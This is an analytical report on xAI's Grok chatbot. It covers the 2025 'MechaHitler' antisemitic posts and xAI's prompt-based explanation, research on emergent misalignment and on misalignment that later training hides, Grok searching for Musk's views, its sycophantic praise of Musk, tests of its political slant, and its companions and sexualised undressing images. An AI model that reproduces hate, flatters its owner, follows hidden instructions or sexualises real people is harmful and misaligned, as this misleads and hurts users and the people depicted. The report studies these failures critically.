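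Experts also doubted that the published line could have done this alone. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that if a single prompt line was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, that was "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He thought a change in training was more likely. In the newsletter post *No, Grok, No*, Mowshowitz was confident that adding the line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar. Both men commented before xAI disclosed the old instructions, so they cast more doubt on the published line as the sole cause than on xAI's explanation.

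The Hollywood replies are a more serious problem for xAI because they came before the update it blames. Grok named "Jewish executives" on 5 July, two days before that update and a day before the new lines appeared in the public prompt. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* reports that the press had picked up the story by Sunday 6 July, so the order of events is fairly clear.

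There are several possible explanations. xAI may have been using the new lines before it published them, since it seems to have copied its prompts across by hand. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed xAI had also removed warnings about X posts and search results. Or xAI may have changed the model. In any case, Grok was repeating an antisemitic trope before the old instructions came back. The earlier replies were milder and attributed much of the trope to "critics", so the old instructions may have turned an existing tendency into open praise of Hitler.

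### Can the three explanations all be true?

On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". In its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed the code update, which it called "independent of the underlying language model". The same day, Musk posted that it was "surprisingly hard to avoid both" MechaHitler and a "woke" chatbot, which he described more crudely. In a post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix this with the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the model before post-training, shaped only by its training data.

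Musk's remark about compliance fits xAI's account well, because a bot that has to match the tone of a thread will go along with whoever sets the tone. But the word "manipulated" puts too much blame on users. Some of Grok's Nazi references were unprompted, according to Engadget, and it made the remark about Steinberg's surname when a user had asked it to identify a person. Screenshots are imperfect evidence, though, because a post can contain invisible instructions to Grok, as Mowshowitz warns. Messing thought Musk had a point about manipulation but that it couldn't explain all of the pro-Nazi posts.

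Musk's remark about "garbage" is harder to reconcile with the apology. If "independent of the underlying language model" means that nobody had changed the model, there is some evidence for it. Mowshowitz found no reports of similar behaviour in the private Grok app, and xAI said that the fault had affected no other service. But the model must have played some part, because it could follow an instruction to match a neo-Nazi's tone fluently only if it had learned how neo-Nazis write. The Intercept (2025) puts most of the blame on the training data, describing the posts as part of a pattern that comes from training chatbots on "social media slop".

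So the old instructions could have triggered the posts while the training data supplied their content. Musk may also have been talking about a different problem. Deleting some lines could end the outburst, but he wanted a chatbot that was neither left-leaning nor extremist, and he had found that he couldn't get one by rewording the prompt. A commentator who posts as roon had made much the same point a few days earlier, in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that using a prompt to push a model against its trained outlook makes it "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions".

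Two other claims do conflict with xAI's account. According to Futurism, a person who had worked closely with Grok models told The Information, a technology news site, that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that a new version on X seemed to lack basic controls that developers usually add in post-training. 80,000 Hours mentions evidence that xAI had quietly put a new reasoning model on X that weekend. If either claim is right, xAI had changed the model. Both claims are second-hand, while xAI says it ran experiments. But xAI was launching a new model that week and had an obvious interest in blaming something other than the model.

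### Experiments on prompts and personas

The New York Times tested how much system prompts affect Grok's answers. It used xAI's programming interface to ask Grok 41 political questions under the prompts in force on different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. When the reporters asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

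A few sentences in the prompt can therefore shift Grok's politics considerably. They don't do so on every subject, which supports Musk's complaint about the limits of prompts. But the Times measured political slant, not antisemitism, and it doesn't appear to have tested the three lines that xAI blamed. xAI says it simulated the original threads after its repair, but released no results. No outside researcher seems to have published a test of those lines on Grok or any other model, although the wording is public and the test would be inexpensive.

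There is much more research on a related effect in training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, training it further on a small set of examples. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the team called emergent misalignment. It did so in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so bad code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have taken on the character of someone who would write such code maliciously.

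Other researchers have since looked for this character inside models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared a model's internal activity before and after such training. They found a pattern they called a toxic persona feature, which controlled the malicious answers more strongly than any other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a more direct test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model anyone can download. Blocking a small group of persona patterns throughout the harmful training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the patterns to the original model, which had received no harmful training, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

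These patterns appear to come from ordinary writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening individual features in four open models. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

This research suggests how Grok could have gone from mocking political correctness to calling itself MechaHitler. If its training data links bluntness about race, contempt for the media and Hitler jokes to one sort of person, asking for some of these traits may bring out the rest. Mowshowitz raised emergent misalignment as a possible cause at the time. But most of these experiments changed a model by training it or altering its internal activity, whereas xAI blamed text in a prompt. The closest parallel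 is a 2025 paper, cited in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), that reports broad misalignment from narrow examples in the prompt alone. When Grok replies to a thread of hostile posts, those posts are also examples in its prompt.

Grok's inconsistency on 8 July suggests that its character had not changed completely. It praised Hitler when people baited it, then called him a genocidal monster when asked to follow up. It also still told people that Trump had damaged the National Weather Service. A bot that mirrors whoever is talking to it would behave like this, so the inconsistency supports xAI's account. The quick repair is weaker evidence. Grok returned within days, which fits xAI only having to delete some lines. But Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples, so xAI could probably have retrained Grok as quickly.

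### Accident or predictable result?

xAI almost certainly didn't want these posts. They overshadowed the launch of Grok 4, and the company disabled the bot on the day it noticed them. Some critics replied that Grok had only expressed Musk's own views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, called this "over-cynical". In the exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that Musk neither intended the episode nor gained from it, because it made his fight against "woke" AI look bad and alienated powerful people. Mowshowitz agreed that Musk would have prevented it if he had known.

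Even so, xAI had good reason to expect that if it told a public bot to match users' tone, some users would get it to sound like a Nazi. In 2016, users got Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay to praise Hitler less than a day after its launch. According to 80,000 Hours, the account that introduced Grok to the name MechaHitler had been posting for years about bringing Tay back.

The old lines also fit xAI's aim of making Grok blunter, as did the published line and Musk's request for "politically incorrect" facts. Another of the restored instructions called Grok "maximally based", internet slang for stating unpopular opinions without shame. A similar slip at a company with a more cautious chatbot would probably have restored a more cautious prompt. xAI had withdrawn the old lines at some point, but it never said why or whether anyone had seen the danger.

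xAI's description of its testing raises another doubt. The company said that before it connects a new model to @grok, it tests the bot's special prompt against the range of "personas on X", and that it has standard tests for other changes too. It did not say whether the update of 7 July went through them. If it did, the tests failed to catch a bot that would praise Hitler. If it didn't, a change to Grok's instructions had again reached the public without proper review, less than two months after xAI promised to prevent this.

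In xAI's defence, The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism* summarises CNN reporting that other AI programs have behaved similarly and that researchers still find gaps in their safeguards. Leaving a gap open for 16 hours on a public account, however, is more serious than having one found in a test.

Musk's behaviour afterwards does not suggest that the episode changed his approach. According to 80,000 Hours, he joined X users who were mourning the end of the "resurrection" of Tay. When Grok named misinformation among the possible threats to Western civilisation, Musk apologised to the user and promised to fix the answer in the morning. The return of the old lines was an accident, but xAI had made such an accident likely and done little to guard against it. This fits better with the view that the company tolerates scandals than with the view that it seeks them.

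### The racist posts of March 2026

In early March 2026, users began asking @grok for "vulgar" comments with no restraint. Sky News found replies full of racist abuse and profanities about Islam and Hinduism (Harris, 2026, *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*). Some of the cruellest posts were about football rivalries. Grok falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. According to DIGIT, when an account with Celtic branding asked for insults about Rangers, Grok blamed that club for the 1971 Ibrox disaster, which killed 66. Liverpool and Manchester United demanded that X remove the posts (Vurley, 2026, *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'*).

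Sky News reported that X's safety teams were urgently investigating. Reuters reported in *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) that neither X nor xAI immediately answered its questions. The next day, a committee of British MPs questioned Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, about the posts, Sky News reported. He said that X had acted on posts and that engineers were working to prevent more, according to the news aggregator Particle. X does not seem to have published its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the prompt, the model or a filter was at fault.

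In July Grok picked up hatred from the thread and sometimes introduced it without being asked, whereas in March users asked directly for vulgarity. Grok could have complied without any of the three old lines in its prompt. Musk's diagnosis that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", a fault he had said xAI was addressing, fits the March posts better than the July ones. The March posts also suggest that the promised ban on hate speech was incomplete. Sky News saw other vulgar requests go unanswered, so some filter may have been working, but it let through abuse of entire religions.

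The repair seems to have held on Nazism itself. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok and several rivals with two kinds of user, one neutral and one who complained that history judges the Nazis "way too harshly". Grok's answers to the second user scored 10, the strongest condemnation on the scale, at every turn, as did those from GPT, Claude and Gemma.

But direct questions about Nazism are an easier test than a hostile thread on X. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that later harmless training could hide a model's misalignment from general tests without removing it. The bad behaviour returned when prompts resembled the original harmful training. Nobody has shown that Grok has such a hidden fault. Replaying the threads of 8 July on the current reply bot, with the trolls' posts included, would be a more demanding test.

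## Grok and Elon Musk's own opinions

Nearly everyone condemns Nazism, so a developer can easily decide that its chatbot should too. It is harder to decide how the chatbot should respond when someone asks for its opinion on abortion, Gaza or immigration, because people disagree about them. The chatbot can decline to answer, set out several views, give a deliberately provocative answer, or take its owner's side. xAI says that Grok seeks the truth, but in the week of the "MechaHitler" posts, users noticed that it was also looking up Elon Musk's opinions.

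### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

Grok 4, a reasoning model that xAI launched on 9 July 2025, writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It can search the web and X during these steps, and it shows users a version of them. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4 about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

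In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes buying a subscription to check this and seeing the same thing on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and demanded a one-word answer. Grok first wrote that it had no personal opinions and that a search might help with a controversial topic. It searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

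The Decoder reported that other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and the First Amendment, and that the news site TechCrunch saw one when it asked about immigration.

Grok's searches are better evidence than its commentary on them, which may be wrong about what produced the answer. Grok did search for posts by Musk, and Willison could list the results. It is less clear that those posts decided the answer, since Grok might have said "Israel" without them. Testing this would require asking the question many times with Musk's posts available and many times without, which nobody seems to have done. When one user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

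### Why a model might consult its owner unasked

Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither told it to consult Musk. Instead, the prompt told Grok to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. It also allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to anyone who explicitly asked, so xAI didn't seem to be hiding them.

Willison's best guess was that Grok turned to Musk's views because of who made it. The question asks whom "you" support. Grok has learned that an AI has no opinions, but the user insists on a one-word answer, so it needs something that could pass for its opinion. The prompt identifies xAI as its developer, and Grok has learned from its training data that Musk owns xAI. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* describes a screenshot that includes the line, "As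 Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

Grok's response to a slightly reworded question supports this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok no longer had to find an opinion of its own. It ran five searches and wrote a long comparison with a table of arguments for each side, despite being told to answer in a single word. This was a single trial, but xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The company said that when the model was asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that it had no opinion and looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company".

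Neither Willison nor xAI ruled out that post-training contributed. If xAI's raters had rewarded answers that Musk would like, Grok could have learned to look up his views without any written instruction. On the other hand, any chatbot could infer that it should look up its maker's views. A search for Sam Altman's opinion on abortion would probably return much less than a search for Musk's, because Musk posts about politics constantly.

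xAI changed the prompt within days. A new line told Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". According to The Decoder (2025), the company also said that referring to Musk's views was not right for a truth-seeking AI and that it wanted to fix the model itself. This was a quick and fairly open response. It also suggests that xAI considered the new line a stopgap.

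The line can stop Grok from looking Musk up, but it can't remove opinions the model has already learned. Howard could count citations because Grok's research was visible. A model that had learned Musk's opinions in training wouldn't need to search for them, and its reasoning might never mention him. Detecting this influence requires measuring the answers themselves.

### The praise of November 2025

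In November 2025, in the week xAI released Grok 4.1, the chatbot began to praise Musk extravagantly. Its posts described him as the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness", fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. They also favored him over the boxer Mike Tyson and the actor Tom Cruise. Many of the posts then disappeared, and Engadget believed xAI was deleting them.

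On 20 November Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had "unfortunately manipulated" Grok into saying "absurdly positive things about me", and added a crude insult about himself. Adversarial prompting means wording requests to get an output that the developer doesn't want. Some users certainly did this. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) cites a Rolling Stone report that users were baiting the bot with increasingly absurd contests. But The Daily Beast found that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without being asked to.

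Baiting explains how the comparisons became so silly, but it doesn't readily explain why Musk kept winning them, unless users chose only contests he was likely to win. A fair test would ask the same questions about another billionaire, and would also ask who was worse at something. Another possible cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk* lists a report that Grok 4.1 was more prone to it than its predecessor. But a sycophantic model should go along with a joke about Musk's weakness as readily as one about his greatness. xAI doesn't appear to have published a technical explanation of the kind it gave in July, so the cause remains uncertain.

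The new line in the July prompt probably couldn't have prevented this, because it barred Grok from adopting Musk's beliefs but not from admiring him.

### What xAI told its raters

In February 2025 Business Insider published details of documents that xAI gave its AI tutors, who rate Grok's answers. According to CBS News's summary of the report, xAI told the tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It also told them that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" and should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

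Such instructions affect the model through many small judgments. For example, a tutor decides that an answer about the gender pay gap takes a progressive assumption for granted, and gives it a lower score or rewrites it. Training then makes similar answers less likely. If tutors look for progressive assumptions but not conservative ones, they push the model to the right.

That push could still make Grok more neutral if the model leaned left to begin with. Judging whether xAI corrected too little or too much requires measuring Grok's answers, which several teams have tried to do.

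### What the tests of Grok's politics found

The New York Times tested Grok's successive prompts and found that xAI's changes moved more than half of the answers to the right. But about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

One possible reason is that the prompts described an attitude more than a set of policies. They told Grok to be independent, to distrust the media and not to mind being politically incorrect. A person with that attitude might well be a libertarian, who wants the state to leave businesses and private lives alone and so is on the right about taxes and often on the left about abortion. This is only a guess, and it doesn't fit every answer. On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but three days later, under a new prompt, it called the idea "subjective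 fluff" and said there were two.

The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. The Decoder reported that its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that those instructions caused much of the slant in Grok's answers on X.

Academic researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, including xAI, and had more than 10,000 people in the United States rate the slant of the replies. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. One of the researchers writes in *AI’s Political Architecture* that participants judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models available by late summer 2025.

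The audit and the Times could both be right. The Times compared Grok's answers as its instructions changed, while the audit compared Grok with its rivals, so Grok could have moved to the right and still be on the left. The audit's result would also be easier to understand if the researchers used Grok without the prompts that xAI uses on X.

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six newer models with questions from researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth. The Post switched off personalization and asked for 30-word answers, and a reporter judged whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The figures below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

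| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

There is only thin evidence for the headlines that even Grok leaned left. Judging by the percentages, Grok was apparently asked about 30 questions, so it gave roughly twelve answers with only left-leaning arguments and ten with only right-leaning ones. If two of the left-leaning answers had been different, the result would have been tied or reversed.

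Mediaite called Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced, and both come out 7 points to the left when right-leaning answers are subtracted from left-leaning ones. Gemini presented both sides in nearly every answer, while Grok took one side in almost three-quarters of its answers, which happened to divide fairly evenly between left and right. Someone who asked Grok a single question would therefore usually hear only one side. On trans rights, Grok took the right-leaning side, which matches Musk's public position, and The Decoder suspected that someone had intervened on that topic. That may be so, but ten of Grok's answers leaned right, so a match with Musk on one topic is weak evidence of intervention.

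### Why forced choices and conversations disagree

In October 2026, Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor. It told them, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

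These figures, including Grok's 92% for Republicans, don't measure how strong a model's preference is. Suppose a model finds the arguments for one party slightly better, by 55 to 45, and always names the candidate it rates higher. It will name that party's candidate in every race, despite its mild preference. Asked an open question, the same model might give both parties almost equal space. Adding more races doesn't help much, because the candidates' parties are the same each time and the 500 questions are partly repeats of one question.

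Local facts made some difference to Grok's picks. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 races (65%) in heavily Democratic districts. Parikh also found that Grok was more likely to choose a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as accusations of harassment or Nazi sympathies.

Forcing a chatbot to choose can also produce an opinion it wouldn't otherwise express. Convovo used the developers' programming interfaces. When it asked the consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT directly, both declined to recommend anyone, and OpenAI argued that this is what people actually experience. Parikh replied that simple prompts got round the refusals and produced largely the same recommendations. He was more worried about general conversations, in which a user asks which issues matter and who has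 the best position on them. Grok tended to search for candidates' views on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more for healthcare and abortion. A model's choice of issues can largely determine how the candidates compare, even before it reads about them.

Grok's Republican picks seem to depend heavily on what it searches for and finds. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that with web search switched off, Grok declined to choose in 27 of a sample of 30 races. The researchers also noticed extra instructions, invisible to the person asking, in some of the requests to Grok, and these may have affected its choices.

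The same version of Grok can even land on different sides of the centre in different tests. The Blaze's *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* describes an amateur project that gave chatbots the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements, at least five times each. Grok 4.3 came out right of centre, and further right than the later Grok 4.5 and 4.6. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave slightly more left-leaning than right-leaning answers. The two tests asked different questions, and the quiz required a position on every statement, while the Post's 30-word answers left room for arguments on both sides.

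The best way to learn how Grok will affect voters would be to study long, ordinary conversations. These are also the hardest to score, which is probably why most published numbers come from short answers.

### How often Grok contradicts Musk

If xAI wanted Grok to repeat Musk's opinions, it has often failed. *Sam Altman Points Out That Elon Musk's "Anti-Woke" Grok AI* (Tangermann) describes an early version that named Kamala Harris as the better president, although Musk had campaigned for Donald Trump. In 2025 Grok ranked Trump among the worst presidents and cited a survey that gave him 10.92 points out of 100, according to *Wake Up Sheeple* (Al-Sibai). That November, a conservative writer at PJ Media (2025) showed Grok a California ballot and asked how to fill it in. Grok recommended voting yes on Proposition 50, the Democrats' plan to redraw the state's congressional districts.

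Musk has complained about such answers in public, which suggests that he does not fully control Grok's opinions. When Grok relied on Media Matters, a progressive watchdog that he was suing, he wrote "Shame on you" to Grok and told it, "Your sourcing is terrible." According to Musk Watch, he added that Grok would be updated that week.

The evidence can be mixed, as in an exchange in November 2026. Musk asked Grok about a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade, and Grok called its claims "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk had been replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered "Yes," quoted the account's praise of Nazis, and added that Musk had replied to and shared the account several times before. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) treats this as the chatbot turning on its creator. But Grok's answers suited whoever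 was asking, first Musk and then his critic, so it may simply have been agreeing with the user. The account's own posts did support the second answer, however.

### How well "truth-seeking" describes the record

Musk has said that xAI aims for "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". There is a serious case for this aim. Most chatbots lean left in most of these tests, and Democrats notice it as well as Republicans. If the web pages a model learns from and the people who rate its answers share the same assumptions, nobody involved may notice the resulting mistakes. A developer that deliberately looks for those mistakes could build a more accurate chatbot. The rule against pretending that both sides have merit also fits this aim, since a neutral summary of a settled question misleads people. xAI also disowned Grok's searches for Musk's views and its flattery of him,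 although both faults favoured him.

The problem is how Musk has chosen what to correct. After he complained about Grok's answer on political violence, xAI changed the prompt and Grok blamed the left instead of the right. If xAI had been aiming for accuracy, it would have needed better evidence before changing the answer, and Musk offered none in his complaint.

New England Public Media (2025) reports that when Musk promised to fix Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilization, the answer changed from misinformation to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. No study can establish which threat is greatest, because that depends on what a person values, and xAI seems to have built Musk's values into the new answer. The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* quotes Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher, making the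 general point that facts alone don't settle most political questions, because people also have to add their own values.

Grok's factual accuracy has also been uneven. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes how Grok 3 began to promote fringe views about climate change that earlier versions had not. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler called many of its arguments "well trodden denier talking points". Treating a well-supported finding as one opinion among several breaks xAI's own rule about false balance.

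Some of Grok's mistakes didn't suggest political bias. In September 2026 it repeatedly insisted that an altered photograph from a White House dinner was genuine, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). This suggests that a company's emphasis on truth doesn't guarantee that its model is the most reliable.

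### Why agreeing with Musk isn't the same as provoking people

xAI can change what Grok says about a particular question overnight. It has found it much harder to give Grok a consistent outlook. In March 2026 Musk and xAI promoted Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" model, as Miller reported for Fox News, yet three months later the newer Grok 4.3 still gave the Post slightly more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. A model learns its views on thousands of subjects from the same text, and a developer who corrects one answer can't easily tell which others will move with it. This may be why Musk so often ended up complaining about single replies.

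Steering Grok towards Musk's opinions, even accurately, would be a different strategy from courting outrage. Provocation is meant to attract attention, whereas deference to Musk is most effective when nobody notices it, because users who know that an answer comes from him can discount it. Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, found that people began to mirror a chatbot's bias after only a few interactions, regardless of their own party. An owner who wants to persuade people therefore has reason to prefer a calm and plausible chatbot to a notorious one.

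The two strategies also disappoint different people. An abusive post may drive away advertisers while amusing some subscribers. A chatbot that looks up its owner's views before answering disappoints subscribers who thought they were paying for a rebellious one, and it is no more attractive to a business that wants impartial analysis. Musk did not seem to enjoy the ridicule that Grok's praise of him drew in November 2025, and he disowned the praise within days.

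The evidence that xAI steers Grok towards Musk's opinions is strong for the fertility answer and weak for the searches, but evidence of steering is not evidence that xAI wants scandals. The two aims can even conflict, because a chatbot that is free to offend anyone will sometimes offend Musk.

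## Sexual content as a selling point and the undressing scandal

xAI apologised for the "MechaHitler" posts and told Grok to stop adopting Musk's opinions. It treated sexual content differently. From the summer of 2025 the company built flirtatious characters and a setting for nude images, and it promoted both. At the end of that year, users turned Grok's image tools on photographs of real women and children. xAI had chosen to offer sexual content, but how far it had also chosen this result is disputed.

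### Companions and Spicy mode

In July 2025, within a week of the MechaHitler posts, xAI released "companions", animated characters that talk with users in the Grok app. The best known is Ani, an anime-style woman in a black dress and lace choker. Her manner comes largely from written instructions. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of the Washington Post obtained these from the source code of Grok's website and reported them in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The instructions told Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to be "always a little horny". Another companion's instructions told it to bring up a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled.

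Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that the app gave users video game-style rewards for long relationships. Users who kept up "streaks" of regular use could reach higher relationship levels and unlock special clothing. The app also sent push notifications prompting users to continue sexual scenarios. In long conversations, even companions built for teenagers began to reply with explicit material.

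There is a reasonable case for offering such a product to adults. Erotic fiction is legal, many people enjoy it, and a chatbot that won't write any arguably refuses too much. The main worries are that lonely users will become dependent on a character designed to keep them talking, and that children will gain access to it. But a conversation with Ani involves only the user.

Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and short videos, followed in August 2025. It included a Spicy mode for sexual material, which *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Feature lets you Generate Sexually Explicit Images* (Adarsh, 2025) describes as a paid feature. The Verge soon reported that Spicy mode had made topless deepfakes (realistic fake images of a real person) of the singer Taylor Swift. The user hadn't asked for them, according to NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*. This gave xAI public warning, more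 than four months before the scandal, that its generator would sexualize real people.

Musk seemed keen to compete in this market. In October, when someone posted an AI video of a sexualized robot, he joked in reply that "our competitors do better deep fakes" and that xAI would have to "step up our game". The joke shows that he thought xAI should be good at making sexual video, but it doesn't show that he wanted Grok to undress real people, since the video was of a robot.

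### What former staff told the Washington Post

Siddiqui and colleagues published the fullest account of xAI's strategy in early 2026. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking.

In the spring of 2025, xAI asked its human data team, which oversees the AI tutors who rate Grok's answers, to sign a waiver warning that they would see "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". Human resources later sent the team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. These documents prove little on their own, because a company that wants to block abusive material also needs people to look at it.

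Three people said xAI had originally advised several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 that had changed. One worker on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine, and another said the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. Labelled examples can also teach a filter what to block, but a manager said the team was training Grok to take part in such conversations.

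Business Insider had heard similar accounts from more than 30 current and former xAI workers in September 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025), twelve of them described seeing large amounts of explicit content, including users' requests for child sexual abuse material.

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk repeatedly championed a new measure of success in meetings, "user active seconds", which counts how long people spend talking to Grok. By this measure, a user who spends an hour with Ani counts 180 times as much as one who spends 20 seconds getting the capital of Mongolia, although the second user may have got exactly what he wanted. A company that judges itself this way has a strong reason to build jealous companions.

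The article also reports that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's existing filters were a poor defence because they usually caught child sexual abuse material by matching it against a database of known images, which wouldn't include a newly altered photograph. Two people added that the safety teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact.

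Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the newspaper's detailed request for comment. Some of the sources were anonymous, and former employees may hold grudges. But the reporters had a copy of the waiver and verified the companions' instructions, and anyone could see the products. The evidence for xAI's motives is weaker. The article quotes no document showing that xAI turned to sexual content to raise active seconds, so that claim depends on what people remembered and inferred.

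### How the undressing spread

Users had been asking Grok to undress people since at least the spring of 2025. The worker on the image generator often saw such requests and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about the practice drew more than 27 million views. In December, xAI built its editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a picture there.

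Making the images took no skill. A user tagged @grok under a photograph that someone else had posted and asked for skimpier clothing. Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread, where that person's friends and followers could see it. The bot usually refused to make people fully nude but complied with requests for revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

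On 31 December Musk joined in by asking Grok to show him in a bikini and sharing the result. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* reports that he also responded "Kind hot ngl" ("ngl" means "not gonna lie") to an image of a SpaceX rocket in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok published 311,762 images on X in the nine days before these posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

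The timing suggests that Musk contributed to the craze but didn't start it. Bikini requests had been increasing throughout December, and the editing tools were still new. Many people probably also learned what Grok could do from news coverage in January. Musk's jokes matter more as evidence of his attitude. He was making fun of a picture of himself that he had requested, in threads full of photographs of women who hadn't asked for any edits.

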